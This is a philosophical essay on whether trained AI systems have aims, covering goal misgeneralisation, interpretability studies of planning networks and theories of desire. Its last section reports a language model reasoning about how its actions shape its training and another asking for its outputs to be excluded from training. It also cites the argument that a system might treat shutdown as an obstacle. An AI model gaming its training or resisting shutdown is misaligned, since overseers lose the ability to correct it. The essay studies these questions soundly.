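Even if the predictor has no aims, it is easy to build an agent around it. In the corridor, adding a rule to choose the higher probability of warmth was enough. *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks* describes a more general version, in which a user repeatedly asks what an agent would do to achieve a goal and has another program carry out the answers. If each question included new observations, the combined system would want its goal in the behavioural sense, like the program that stored the instruction "get X".

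The designers plan to use this possibility themselves. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the same kind of mathematics could turn the predictor into an agent with similar guarantees. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reports that critics doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice or arrive in time to matter.

The designers' main safeguard is to have the predictor estimate how likely each proposed action or answer is to cause harm. The system withholds any whose estimated likelihood of harm is too far above that of doing nothing. This gives the system a second standard for ranking outcomes, alongside the goal it is pursuing.

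When the goal is an instruction kept outside the predictor, people can read, change or delete it. That gives them control over the system's aims only if the predictor hasn't acquired aims of its own during training, and they might not be able to tell from its answers alone whether it has.

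## Where aims are found inside trained networks

Training with reward can build an aim into a network, and that aim may differ from the one the engineers rewarded. Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains how this happens by dividing an agent into a planner and an editor. The planner has a learned world model and an initially empty set of desires, and it chooses the plan it desires most. The editor is a simple learning rule that keeps adjusting the desires to reduce the difference between how much the planner desired something and the reward that followed.

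Byrnes uses "desire" to mean anything that leads an agent to choose one option over another. An engineer would call these desires a value function and a reward model, which make up the agent's evaluator.

### How reward edits desires

Suppose the planner gives a scenario 10 points of desire, but the scenario earns a reward of −5, a difference of −15. If the editor corrects a fifth of each difference, the desire falls by 3, to 7. If the scenario earns −5 again, the difference is −12 and the desire falls by 2.4, to 4.6.

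The editor has no information about what caused the bad result, so it uses rules of thumb, such as lowering the value of whatever the planner was thinking about. Suppose a woman eats oysters at a seaside café and falls ill. She might have valued the meal at 10 points, with 5 for the oysters, 3 for the café and 2 for the view of the sea. Taking one point from each lowers the total to 7, but it also makes her a little less fond of sea views, even though the oysters caused the bad reward. How her desires change depends on how she thought about the meal.

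Byrnes concludes that such an agent generally tries to do something other than maximise reward. It can desire only what its world model represents, and the reward signal is at most one of those things. The signal is also unlikely to become what the agent wants most, because credit tends to go to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward, and editing stops once the agent predicts the reward accurately. For example, a child who finds sweets rewarding comes to want sweets. Learning later that sweets work by causing certain signals in her brain creates no new prediction error, so it doesn't make her want the signals. Byrnes expects that an agent may acquire some desire for reward itself, alongside other desires. An agent that understood the editor might try to stop it, as a parent would resist a change that made her stop loving her children.

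The argument covers only agents that learn about reward from experience. A planner that could look up the true reward of any outcome it imagined, as the corridor agent looks up its scores, would pursue reward. Varied experience can also narrow the gap. If the woman enjoyed several more visits to the café without eating oysters, the editor would restore the café's value.

Byrnes thinks people and animals evaluate plans in two layers. Parts of the brain learn perhaps dozens of *assessments* of a plan, such as how likely it is to lead to eating a lot of food. The hypothalamus and brainstem then combine the assessments using a simple desirability function, which they can adjust to the state of the body. For example, if a plan has a 0.9 chance of leading to a large meal, a hungry animal might multiply that by 10 and get 9 points, while an overfull one might multiply it by −10 and get −9. The assessment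 is the same in both cases, so the animal doesn't need to try the meal again before its preference changes.

This design would explain how salt-deficient rats could suddenly approach a cue for a taste they had always disliked. It fits less well with the experiments in which rats had to taste a food in a new bodily state before their planned actions changed. Byrnes also likes the design for AI, because engineers could inspect a short formula and change an agent's motives at once. He does not yet have a specific plan for choosing the assessments.

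### Skills without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave early demonstrations that a trained agent can keep its skills in a new setting but use them for the wrong goal. One agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

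The agent was rewarded for getting the coin. It had an actor, which was its policy, and a critic, a value function that guided the actor's training. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Predicting the agent's behaviour from the critic would therefore have wrongly suggested that it would stop at the wall.

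The score alone might not reveal such a failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a baseline agent collected randomly placed coins 55.5% of the time and the standard trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

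An agent can also come to pursue a means for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When they tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

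Better prediction wouldn't necessarily correct such mistakes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if a planner has a biased reward model, improving the planner's predictions could make it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

### Redirecting a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined another of these agents. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including the distance to the cheese, were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The network therefore seemed to have two aims, and the layout of the maze affected which one it pursued.

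The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. (A channel here is a grid of numbers laid out like the maze.) They replaced the numbers in these channels with those the channels produced in a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at a crucial junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding part of the maze. This didn't work for every location, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

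Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal, but the edits may have changed something closer to a belief about where the cheese is. A hungry man who is convinced that the bread is in the cellar will go there, but he wants bread just as he did before. An edit that made the network prefer the corner to visible cheese, without changing where it located either one, would be better evidence that the researchers had found its goal.

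### A planner that nobody designed

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play Sokoban from reward. The network's layers process the board several times before each move, but its designers gave it no world model or search procedure.

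The researchers used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity. For each square, a probe took the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Their combined predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans improved.

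To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and the long route as the way to start. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using random probes.

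| Layer edited | Walking route: probe | Walking route: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues located a plan that guides the agent's actions. After they successfully edited the plan, the agent still put the boxes on the targets, so they had not located the agent's goal.

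*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network of the same design builds its plans. Some channels hold future moves directly. Erasing what 59 of these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Connections between the channels extend a route one square at a time. A wall produces negative numbers that spread back along the route and remove it. If there are two possible routes for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

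The numbers that store a route therefore also help to rank it, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function. Unlike the reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, these numbers don't reflect a route's length. The network still tends to choose short routes, but only because they usually connect a box to a target before longer ones do. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser*, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning.

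The evidence that the network learned an evaluator is good, and the evaluator is clearly not a separate part of the network. The evidence for an unintended aim is much weaker, because preferring whichever route connects first usually amounts to preferring the shorter one. The network could also be made more skilled without being given a new goal. It had trained on boards 10 squares wide, but multiplying the strength of its route-extending connections by 1.4 enabled it to solve a puzzle 40 squares wide.

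### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes picks a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, even though it writes one word at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line that ended in "rabbit". To trace how the model produced the rhyme, they built a more interpretable copy of the network out of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line.

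Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the final word, but only when the researchers did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" in advance, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time, changing the rest of the line to fit. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

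The researchers located a small goal, the intended end of a line, and its effect on the words leading up to it. They did not locate whatever favoured "rabbit" over "habit". The planned word doesn't show that the model wants to rhyme, because predicting text also requires looking ahead. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call a person who studies the stars. To get "An" right, the model has to anticipate a word that begins with a vowel. A model that only predicted how a poet would finish the couplet would also benefit from working out the rhyme early. Because the model's predictions become the poem, it would be hard to tell here whether the model is predicting "rabbit" or aiming at it.

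### Measuring aims from the outside

Other researchers have tried to measure aims through what language models do and say. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal it has been given:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score its abilities allow − random score)

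In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using an instrument that measured their heights imprecisely. Suppose random choices gave a tower of 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it built one of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness would be (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. The score measures how fully a model uses its abilities, so even a weak model can score 1.

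The researchers estimated each model's abilities from smaller tasks, such as measuring a single block. All the models they tested took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the method is now more interesting than the scores.

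A low score is also hard to interpret. As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, they measured only goals stated in the prompt, and training may have given the models competing aims, such as keeping answers short. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing short answers very effectively. If a model made little effort on the small tasks, the researchers would also underestimate its abilities, and its score for goal-directedness would be too high.

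Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that nobody had put in the prompt. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a *utility*, a number for how much the model favours an outcome, using this formula:

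P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²))

Here the μ's are the average utilities of the two outcomes, the σ²'s are their variances, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, so these models had some way of ranking the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have values "in a meaningful sense".

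Consistent answers aren't enough to support that conclusion. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and nothing depended on their choice. A novelist could answer the same questions consistently on behalf of the thief in her novel, and so could a model that had learned how people or AI assistants usually answer. To show that the ranking works as an evaluator, researchers would have to show that it also guides what a model does on other tasks, and that changing the ranking changes those actions.

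### Encoding a goal and acting on it

In their 2026 maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues also looked inside the language model while it pursued a goal from its prompt. A probe could recover a rough map of the maze from the model's activity, placing the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, even in the largest mazes. The map helps explain some of the model's mistakes, since an average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the recovered one. After the model had reasoned about its move, the map became harder to recover, but the accuracy of a probe for its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

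None of this establishes that the encoded goal drives the model's choices, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. In preliminary tests, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Replacing the activity in one layer, at the positions where they had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the model gave its move. Replacing every layer at the description is almost the same as giving the model a different maze, and replacing every layer just before the move may only copy across the move from the other maze. The model clearly uses the description, but the tests don't show which internal encoding of the goal matters.

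A more informative experiment would put a red square and a blue square in the maze. The experimenter would prompt the model to reach the red one and mention that another player wants to reach the blue one, so the model would encode both goals. The experimenter would then find the activity that marks red as the model's own destination and replace it with the equivalent for blue, leaving the prompt and the encoded positions of both squares unchanged. This edit would have to be maintained at every step, because the model could otherwise recover its original goal from the prompt. If the model headed for blue from different starting points and around new walls, while random edits of the same size had no such effect, the encoding would be driving its choices. If it began to describe blue as its goal but still went to red, the encoding would affect only its descriptions of the goal.

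## Whether a learned evaluator is a desire, and whose

If the experiment with the red and blue squares succeeded, researchers could send the model to the blue square from anywhere in the maze by editing one pattern of activity. They would have found something that ranks outcomes and controls what the model does. Whether it is a desire depends on what a desire is, which philosophers disagree about.

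### Four accounts of desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the most widely held theory, that desiring something is being disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet wants a mango if she would go to the fridge, the shop or a friend, depending on where she thinks she can get one. The condition about belief excludes tics, since a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Dennis Stampe objected that a tennis player who believes a certain way of serving will cause a double fault may become so nervous that he serves that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire as a state whose function is to produce actions. The player's belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them.

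Stampe and Graham Oddie think that to desire something is for it to appear good, in a way more like recognising a face than seeing a colour. Someone can believe that a visit to the dentist would be good without it seeming good to her at all, and on Stampe's view she then doesn't want to go. Lewis's proof doesn't affect this theory, because an appearance isn't a belief. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) trace such evaluative theories back at least to Aristotle, and call the rival view, that desires are simply motivations, the main dogma about desire. Peter Railton combines the two views. He thinks a desire involves a favourable feeling towards an imagined outcome, and that this feeling motivates the person to pursue the outcome and weakens if the outcome proves disappointing.

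Millikan also describes simpler states that represent the world and direct action at once, like the one a bee acquires by watching another bee's dance. Fred Dretske and Timothy Schroeder connect desire to learning. In Schroeder's version, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. For example, Janet wants mangoes if getting one reinforces whatever she did to get it. On this view, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still have desires if it could represent things and learn in this way.

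The table applies these accounts to three kinds of evaluator. "Yes" means that an agent using the evaluator would have a desire, since an unused evaluator doesn't dispose anyone to act.

| Account of desire | Reward model | Value function | Goal photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to act | Yes, if a planner chooses by it | Yes, if it guides choices | Yes, once a planner uses it |
| Appearance of good | Disputable | Disputable | Probably not |
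| Represents and directs at once | Not by itself | Yes, if its output selects the action | No, it only directs |
| Drives reward-based learning | Yes, in Dreamer | Only while the agent is learning | No |

On the dispositional theory, an agent's desires depend on what it would do, whatever engineers call its parts. By this standard, if the CoinRun agent had a desire, it was to keep moving right, past the spot its critic rated highest.

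Schroeder's theory has the stranger consequence that an agent can lose its desires while behaving exactly as before. Dreamer's reward model counts as a desire under the theory because it drives learning, so it no longer counts once engineers stop the training. A person who lost the ability to learn from reward would presumably still want to eat, which counts against the reply that the agent then acts only from habit.

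On Stampe and Oddie's theory, a desire is a representation, so if wanting requires something "beyond representation", that must mean something beyond representing facts. A world model represents that the cup will be in the gripper after a certain movement, and a desire would represent that outcome as good. For Aquinas, representing the outcome as good would still be apprehension, and appetite would come after it.

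It is hard to say whether any evaluator represents an outcome as good. RoboJEPA's evaluator measures how closely an outcome resembles a photograph, which is different from how good the outcome is. A value function is closer to representing goodness, because it scores very different situations on one scale, according to how much reward should follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem about rats, which seem to want to escape from cats but probably have no idea of goodness. If the theory requires such an idea, it seems to imply that rats have no desires. If it requires only something that marks outcomes as worth approaching or avoiding, a value function may meet that requirement too.

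### A forecast of reward or a desire

A value function could also be a belief about how much reward is coming. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, corrects its estimates. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward the program expected from taking action a in situation s, R is the reward it received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the best action there. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program expected 5 points from opening a door. It opens the door, receives no points, and finds a room from which it expects 8. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The program therefore raises its estimate for opening the door to fit the evidence, as the detective's list should change to fit the evidence.

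But DQN also uses these estimates to choose its actions, taking whichever action has the highest. Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement Learning*, suggests a way to divide the two roles. It describes reward as the intrinsic desirability of a state, and value as the reward one can expect to follow from it. For example, grinding coffee beans has value only because it leads to drinking coffee, which may be worthwhile in itself. On this reading, a value function is mostly a belief about means, and the desire is for whatever earns the reward.

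The estimate alone can't settle whether a learned evaluator is a desire. If a chess program estimates that White will probably win, a commentator can use the estimate to forecast the result without caring who wins, while the program uses it to choose White's moves. It is more useful to test what happens when the rewards change. If DQN is still learning and opening the door stops earning points, its estimate will fall and it will stop opening the door. If the engineers have ended its training, the estimate will stay high and the program will keep opening the door. The estimate is then a bad forecast that nothing corrects, but the program still uses it to rank its options.

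The case for calling a value function a belief would also be stronger if the agent used its estimates for anything besides choosing actions. A person who believes that a road is icy can use this belief to drive carefully, warn a friend or win a bet. Most value functions are not used in so many ways. While an agent is learning, Millikan's idea of a state that both represents and directs seems to fit its value function better than either "belief" or "desire". Once learning stops, the case for calling it a belief becomes much weaker.

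### When a learner counts as an agent

Some definitions of agency don't require desire. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency's essential property as the ability to model what one's possible actions would bring about. RoboJEPA could model the results of its possible actions before anyone gave it a goal photograph.

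Butlin sets a stricter condition. He starts from Dretske's theory of action, illustrated by a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and that state comes to cause pecking because pecking then brings tasty food. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, also satisfies Dretske's conditions. It learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity indicates a panda, but it isn't pursuing anything.

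AlexNet's answers don't affect which image it sees next, and its training corrects each answer separately. DQN's actions change its next situation, and it can learn to give up points now to reach a place where it can earn more later. Butlin calls this *sensitivity to instrumental value*. In his view, a system is an agent if it selects its outputs as a result of learning that has this sensitivity. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices leave the situation unchanged. A program that only plans with a model its programmers supplied isn't an agent either, because it has learned nothing.

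Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that reinforcement learners that search forward with a model can do something we can reasonably call acting for reasons. DQN repeats what has worked before, whereas MuZero compares the outcomes its possible moves would lead to. In Davidson's terms, the model supplies something like the belief, and the evaluator something like the pro-attitude.

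To choose actions for their effects, a system must be able to evaluate outcomes as well as predict them. Butlin imagines a chatbot that can predict how a user would respond to anything it might say. It could choose its words for their effects only if it could also evaluate the conversations that would follow. RoboJEPA is a borderline case because it learned its model and plans several steps ahead but never learned which outcomes to prefer.

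On Butlin's view, agency also depends on history. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy every move of a reinforcement learner. The two could behave identically, but only the original would be an agent, because the copy was rewarded for matching the original and not for what its moves achieved. Butlin accepts this and compares it to biological function, since a heart has the function of pumping because pumping is why hearts evolved. He also holds that a trained agent is still an agent after it stops learning, because its past learning still explains what it does. History may be relevant to whether a network has goals, but it isn't needed to predict the two networks' next moves.

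### Desires in a text file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some AI systems plausibly have desires already. They discuss *language agents*, programs that use a language model to remember, plan and act. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town of such agents. Each character begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and the program adds sentences recording what the character observes. Every night, the language model uses these sentences to plan the character's next day. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

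Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw on several theories of desire. According to Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, cause behaviour and largely obey the rules of everyday psychology. A stored sentence saying that the character wants to hold a party meets all three conditions. Robert Stalnaker holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The character has that disposition. For Davidson and Daniel Dennett, it is enough that attributing beliefs and desires makes sense of the behaviour. The main exceptions are theories that tie desire to conscious experience, such as the view that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it.

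Butlin is more doubtful, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université. He accepts that the characters are agents and represent their goals, but he thinks desire requires more. His example is Warren Quinn's imagined man who compulsively switches on radios but sees nothing good in doing so. The man's compulsion combines with his beliefs to cause action, as a desire would, but it has no connection with anything else he cares about.

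Butlin therefore adds two conditions. First, the system must use its goals in practical reasoning, a process that succeeds or fails by whether it selects actions that serve those goals. Language models learned to predict text, and researchers don't yet know whether they have also acquired this function. Second, the system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, frustration may lead a person to give up one of two conflicting ambitions. Butlin thinks Smallville's characters fail this condition, because designers wrote their goals and the characters' reflection works on their memories rather than on those goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the goals can change over time.

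They also respond to cases like the radio man, suggesting that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning about how to achieve its goals as a whole, and not because of something like an addiction. This explains why the invitations weren't compulsive, but not why the party itself was worth wanting. The radio man could also plan an efficient route past every radio in town. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* also raises the possibility that genuine desires, unlike compulsions, must involve conscious experience.

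But Butlin's second condition may be typical of human desires without being necessary for desire. Suppose a man wakes from brain surgery with a passion for jazz that doesn't fit any of his other tastes. He didn't acquire this passion through a process that makes desires coherent, but if he enjoys jazz and spends his evenings looking for it, it would be odd to deny that he wants to hear it.

Perhaps the language model only works out what a party-planner would do, like the novelist who plans a theft for her character. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini exclude fictional characters with a rule, given in the slides, that something has no mental states if someone else's beliefs and desires about what it does explain everything it does. A puppet has no desires, for example, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain its movements. They think the rule doesn't exclude language agents, because no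 designer has beliefs about their particular outputs.

However, the language model might be a puppeteer, with its own beliefs about what the party-planner would do and a desire to portray her convincingly. That belief and desire could explain every invitation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the agent's cerebral cortex, which would make it part of the agent rather than a separate being. The comparison works best if the model has no aims of its own, which depends on what it learned in training.

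### Purposes that come from someone else

Even if an AI system has something like a desire, the desire may not be its own. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea 2026) summarises Shea's argument in the journal *Mind & Language*. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but thinks these are imposed from outside. Living things have purposes of their own, which arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour". Shea finds nothing equivalent in present AI systems, even those that have begun to pursue goals their makers didn't intend. He doesn't limit such purposes to organisms, and he sees "tiny hints" that AI is moving towards them. He thinks people can decide whether to build systems that go further.

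Haas helps explain the contrast by comparing where machines and animals get their rewards. Researchers set a program's reward to communicate what they want it to achieve. No one sets a reward for a rat eating an apple, so the rat's brain has to turn the taste into one.

One objection is that evolution gave the rat its tastes and gave us ours, so if an aim is borrowed whenever it came from outside, all our basic aims are borrowed. Shea could reply that evolution has no purposes, so the rat isn't serving anyone else's. But this reply doesn't cover sheepdogs. Shepherds bred them to herd because herding was useful to the shepherds, and a sheepdog's urge to herd is still its own. An aim can therefore originate in someone else's purposes and still belong to the animal that has it. If AI systems are different, they must lack something else that the dog has.

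Another difficulty is that some aims are unintended. Nobody wanted the key-collecting agent to gather useless keys, so it is odd to say that someone imposed this purpose on it. Shea could compare the agent to a clock that runs fast, which is faulty but has no purpose of its own. But the agent went out of its way to reach the keys, whereas the clock does nothing to stay fast.

A system with a borrowed purpose can also do as much harm as one with a purpose of its own. A guided missile has only a borrowed purpose, but if it locks on to an airliner, the passengers are in just as much danger. Shea's distinction may affect whether we owe an AI system anything, or who is to blame for what it does, but it doesn't make the system less effective at reaching its target.

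Shea's *Representation and Agency* also discusses what holds an agent's goals together. A guest at a buffet wants food and wants his friends to think well of him. If he gorges himself one minute and refuses to eat the next, he may fail at both. Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that AI systems become more like agents as they get better mechanisms for avoiding such conflicts. This is a matter of degree, since people are often inconsistent too. The need for these mechanisms grows as planning becomes more sophisticated, because one action can undermine another in more ways.

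Reinforcement learners have a simple mechanism of this kind, because reward puts all their options on one scale. The maze network with two apparent aims may have been less unified. But an agent can consistently pursue someone else's goals, as a conscientious employee might, so unity alone doesn't show that the goals are its own.

### Having something at stake

The difference between the sheepdog and the program might be that the sheepdog has to keep itself alive. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane argues that a system is an agent only if its goals don't depend on a human's. A thermostat regulates the temperature without having that as a goal. AI agents develop unexpected sub-goals, but Cochrane thinks these mean nothing apart from the aims people gave the agents. Similarly, a footballer may try to run past a defender, but only because he wants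 to score. Cochrane argues that living things can generate their own goals because their mental activity grows out of the processes that constantly rebuild their bodies and keep them alive.

Cochrane's argument explains why hunger belongs to the animal that feels it, but it is less clear why other goals should need the same source. People go on hunger strike, and some die for a cause. Cochrane can say that their minds developed from survival processes even though some of their goals now conflict with survival. But if a goal can become so independent of its origin in people, he needs to explain why it couldn't in a machine. A footballer who kept dribbling round defenders after the match ended would seem to be doing it for its own sake, and the key-collecting agent did something similar.

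Self-preservation isn't enough for desire either. Bacteria repair themselves and reproduce, but few people think they want anything. Engineers could also build a robot that recharges its battery and replaces its worn parts. If they did so only to save on maintenance, its self-preservation would serve their purposes, though the same was true of the sheepdog's herding.

*Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk, develops a suggestion from Dennett's late work, which drew on Terrence Deacon. It proposes that complex desires must be built from simpler ones, in parts that each have something at stake. For example, a company still aims to make a profit after replacing an employee, but a volunteer club's aims change when it gains or loses members, because they come from what its members want. By this standard AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, doesn't care about winning, because none of its parts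 cares about anything. The same may be true of language models, which Keith Frankish calls "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a lot but have no desires.

Another claim in the proposal is that a system with distributed goals is harder to fool. Someone could satisfy a company's desire for profit by altering a spreadsheet, but to deceive a club he would have to deceive each member in a different way. This seems an advantage, and it doesn't depend on living tissue. According to the abstract, non-biological systems could also have the right organisation. An AI might judge its plans by dozens of separate measures, as Byrnes thinks brains do, and this would make it harder to fool whether or not the measures cared about anything.

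In this comparison, the members' desires explain the club's aims, but it doesn't follow that the club itself wants anything, or that every desire needs smaller desires beneath it. If every desire needed smaller ones, there would be no first desires. Deacon argues that the simplest purposes come from physical processes that keep each other going. Those processes don't have desires in any ordinary sense, so at some point desire has to come from parts that have none. A defender of AI desires can then ask why desire couldn't come from the parts of a network.

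Soares argues that a system good at overcoming obstacles could treat being switched off as another obstacle, even with nothing at stake. The abstract may therefore be too hopeful in suggesting that an AI indifferent to its goals would be easier to shut down safely than one that really cared, which would be more likely to resist.

### Artefacts and natures

Thomists reach a similar conclusion from Aquinas's claim that appetite follows from a thing's nature. One of them, Edward Feser, uses the example of a hammock made from living vines. The vines tend by nature to take in water and grow, but not to hold someone up while he sleeps. That purpose comes from the person who tied them together. On this view, a computer is like the hammock. Its metal and silicon have their own tendencies, but running a planner isn't one of them, so the planner's goal belongs to the people who arranged the parts.

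The objection depends on whether the computer is a single thing with its own tendencies or a collection of parts that someone has put to use. The fact that people made it doesn't settle this, because Feser allows that people can produce things with natures of their own, such as new breeds of dog or water synthesised in a laboratory.

Aquinas's own description of nature gives the other side some support. In his commentary on Aristotle's *Physics*, he compares nature to a shipbuilder who could give timbers the power to move themselves into the form of a ship. Machine learning looks a little like this, since the Sokoban network's route-extending connections developed during training and were not written by hand.

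A Thomist can reply that the silicon could run a spreadsheet just as well, whereas a sheep's flesh can't stop being a sheep's without dying. This difference is serious, but it supports the Thomist's conclusion only if appetite requires a nature in this strong sense. People who don't accept Aquinas's physics have little independent reason to think it does. They might count a trained network as a single thing because its parts work together to control behaviour, whatever hardware it runs on.

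### A model that considers its own training

Systems that help determine their own later aims might be among Shea's hints of a move towards purposes of one's own. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, 2026) describes a language model that occasionally reasons about how its actions might affect later models. In some cases, GLM-5.3 reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour. In others, it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding what to do.

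Højmark and Newman found this reasoning in transcripts of ordinary tests that didn't mention training or future models, and they hadn't tried to produce it. OpenAI reports similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. That model sometimes wrote requests for its outputs to be left out of training, and sometimes reasoned about what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway.

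This looks more like having aims of one's own than anything the key-collecting agent did. A person who avoids a bar because he doesn't want to become a drinker has a desire about his future desires and acts to control them. If GLM-5.3 were doing the same, it would come closer to meeting Butlin's condition that an agent must revise its desires so that they fit together.

The transcripts support a weaker conclusion. The model could have been repeating ideas from texts about AI training in its training data. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how its work is being tested or scored, and out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 also seemed to be protecting goals that it apparently believed its developers wanted, much as a loyal employee might protect company policies without having chosen them. To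 show that the model had a lasting aim, researchers would have to find that it protected the same goal across many situations, even when doing so hurt its performance on the current task, and that its later versions behaved differently as a result.

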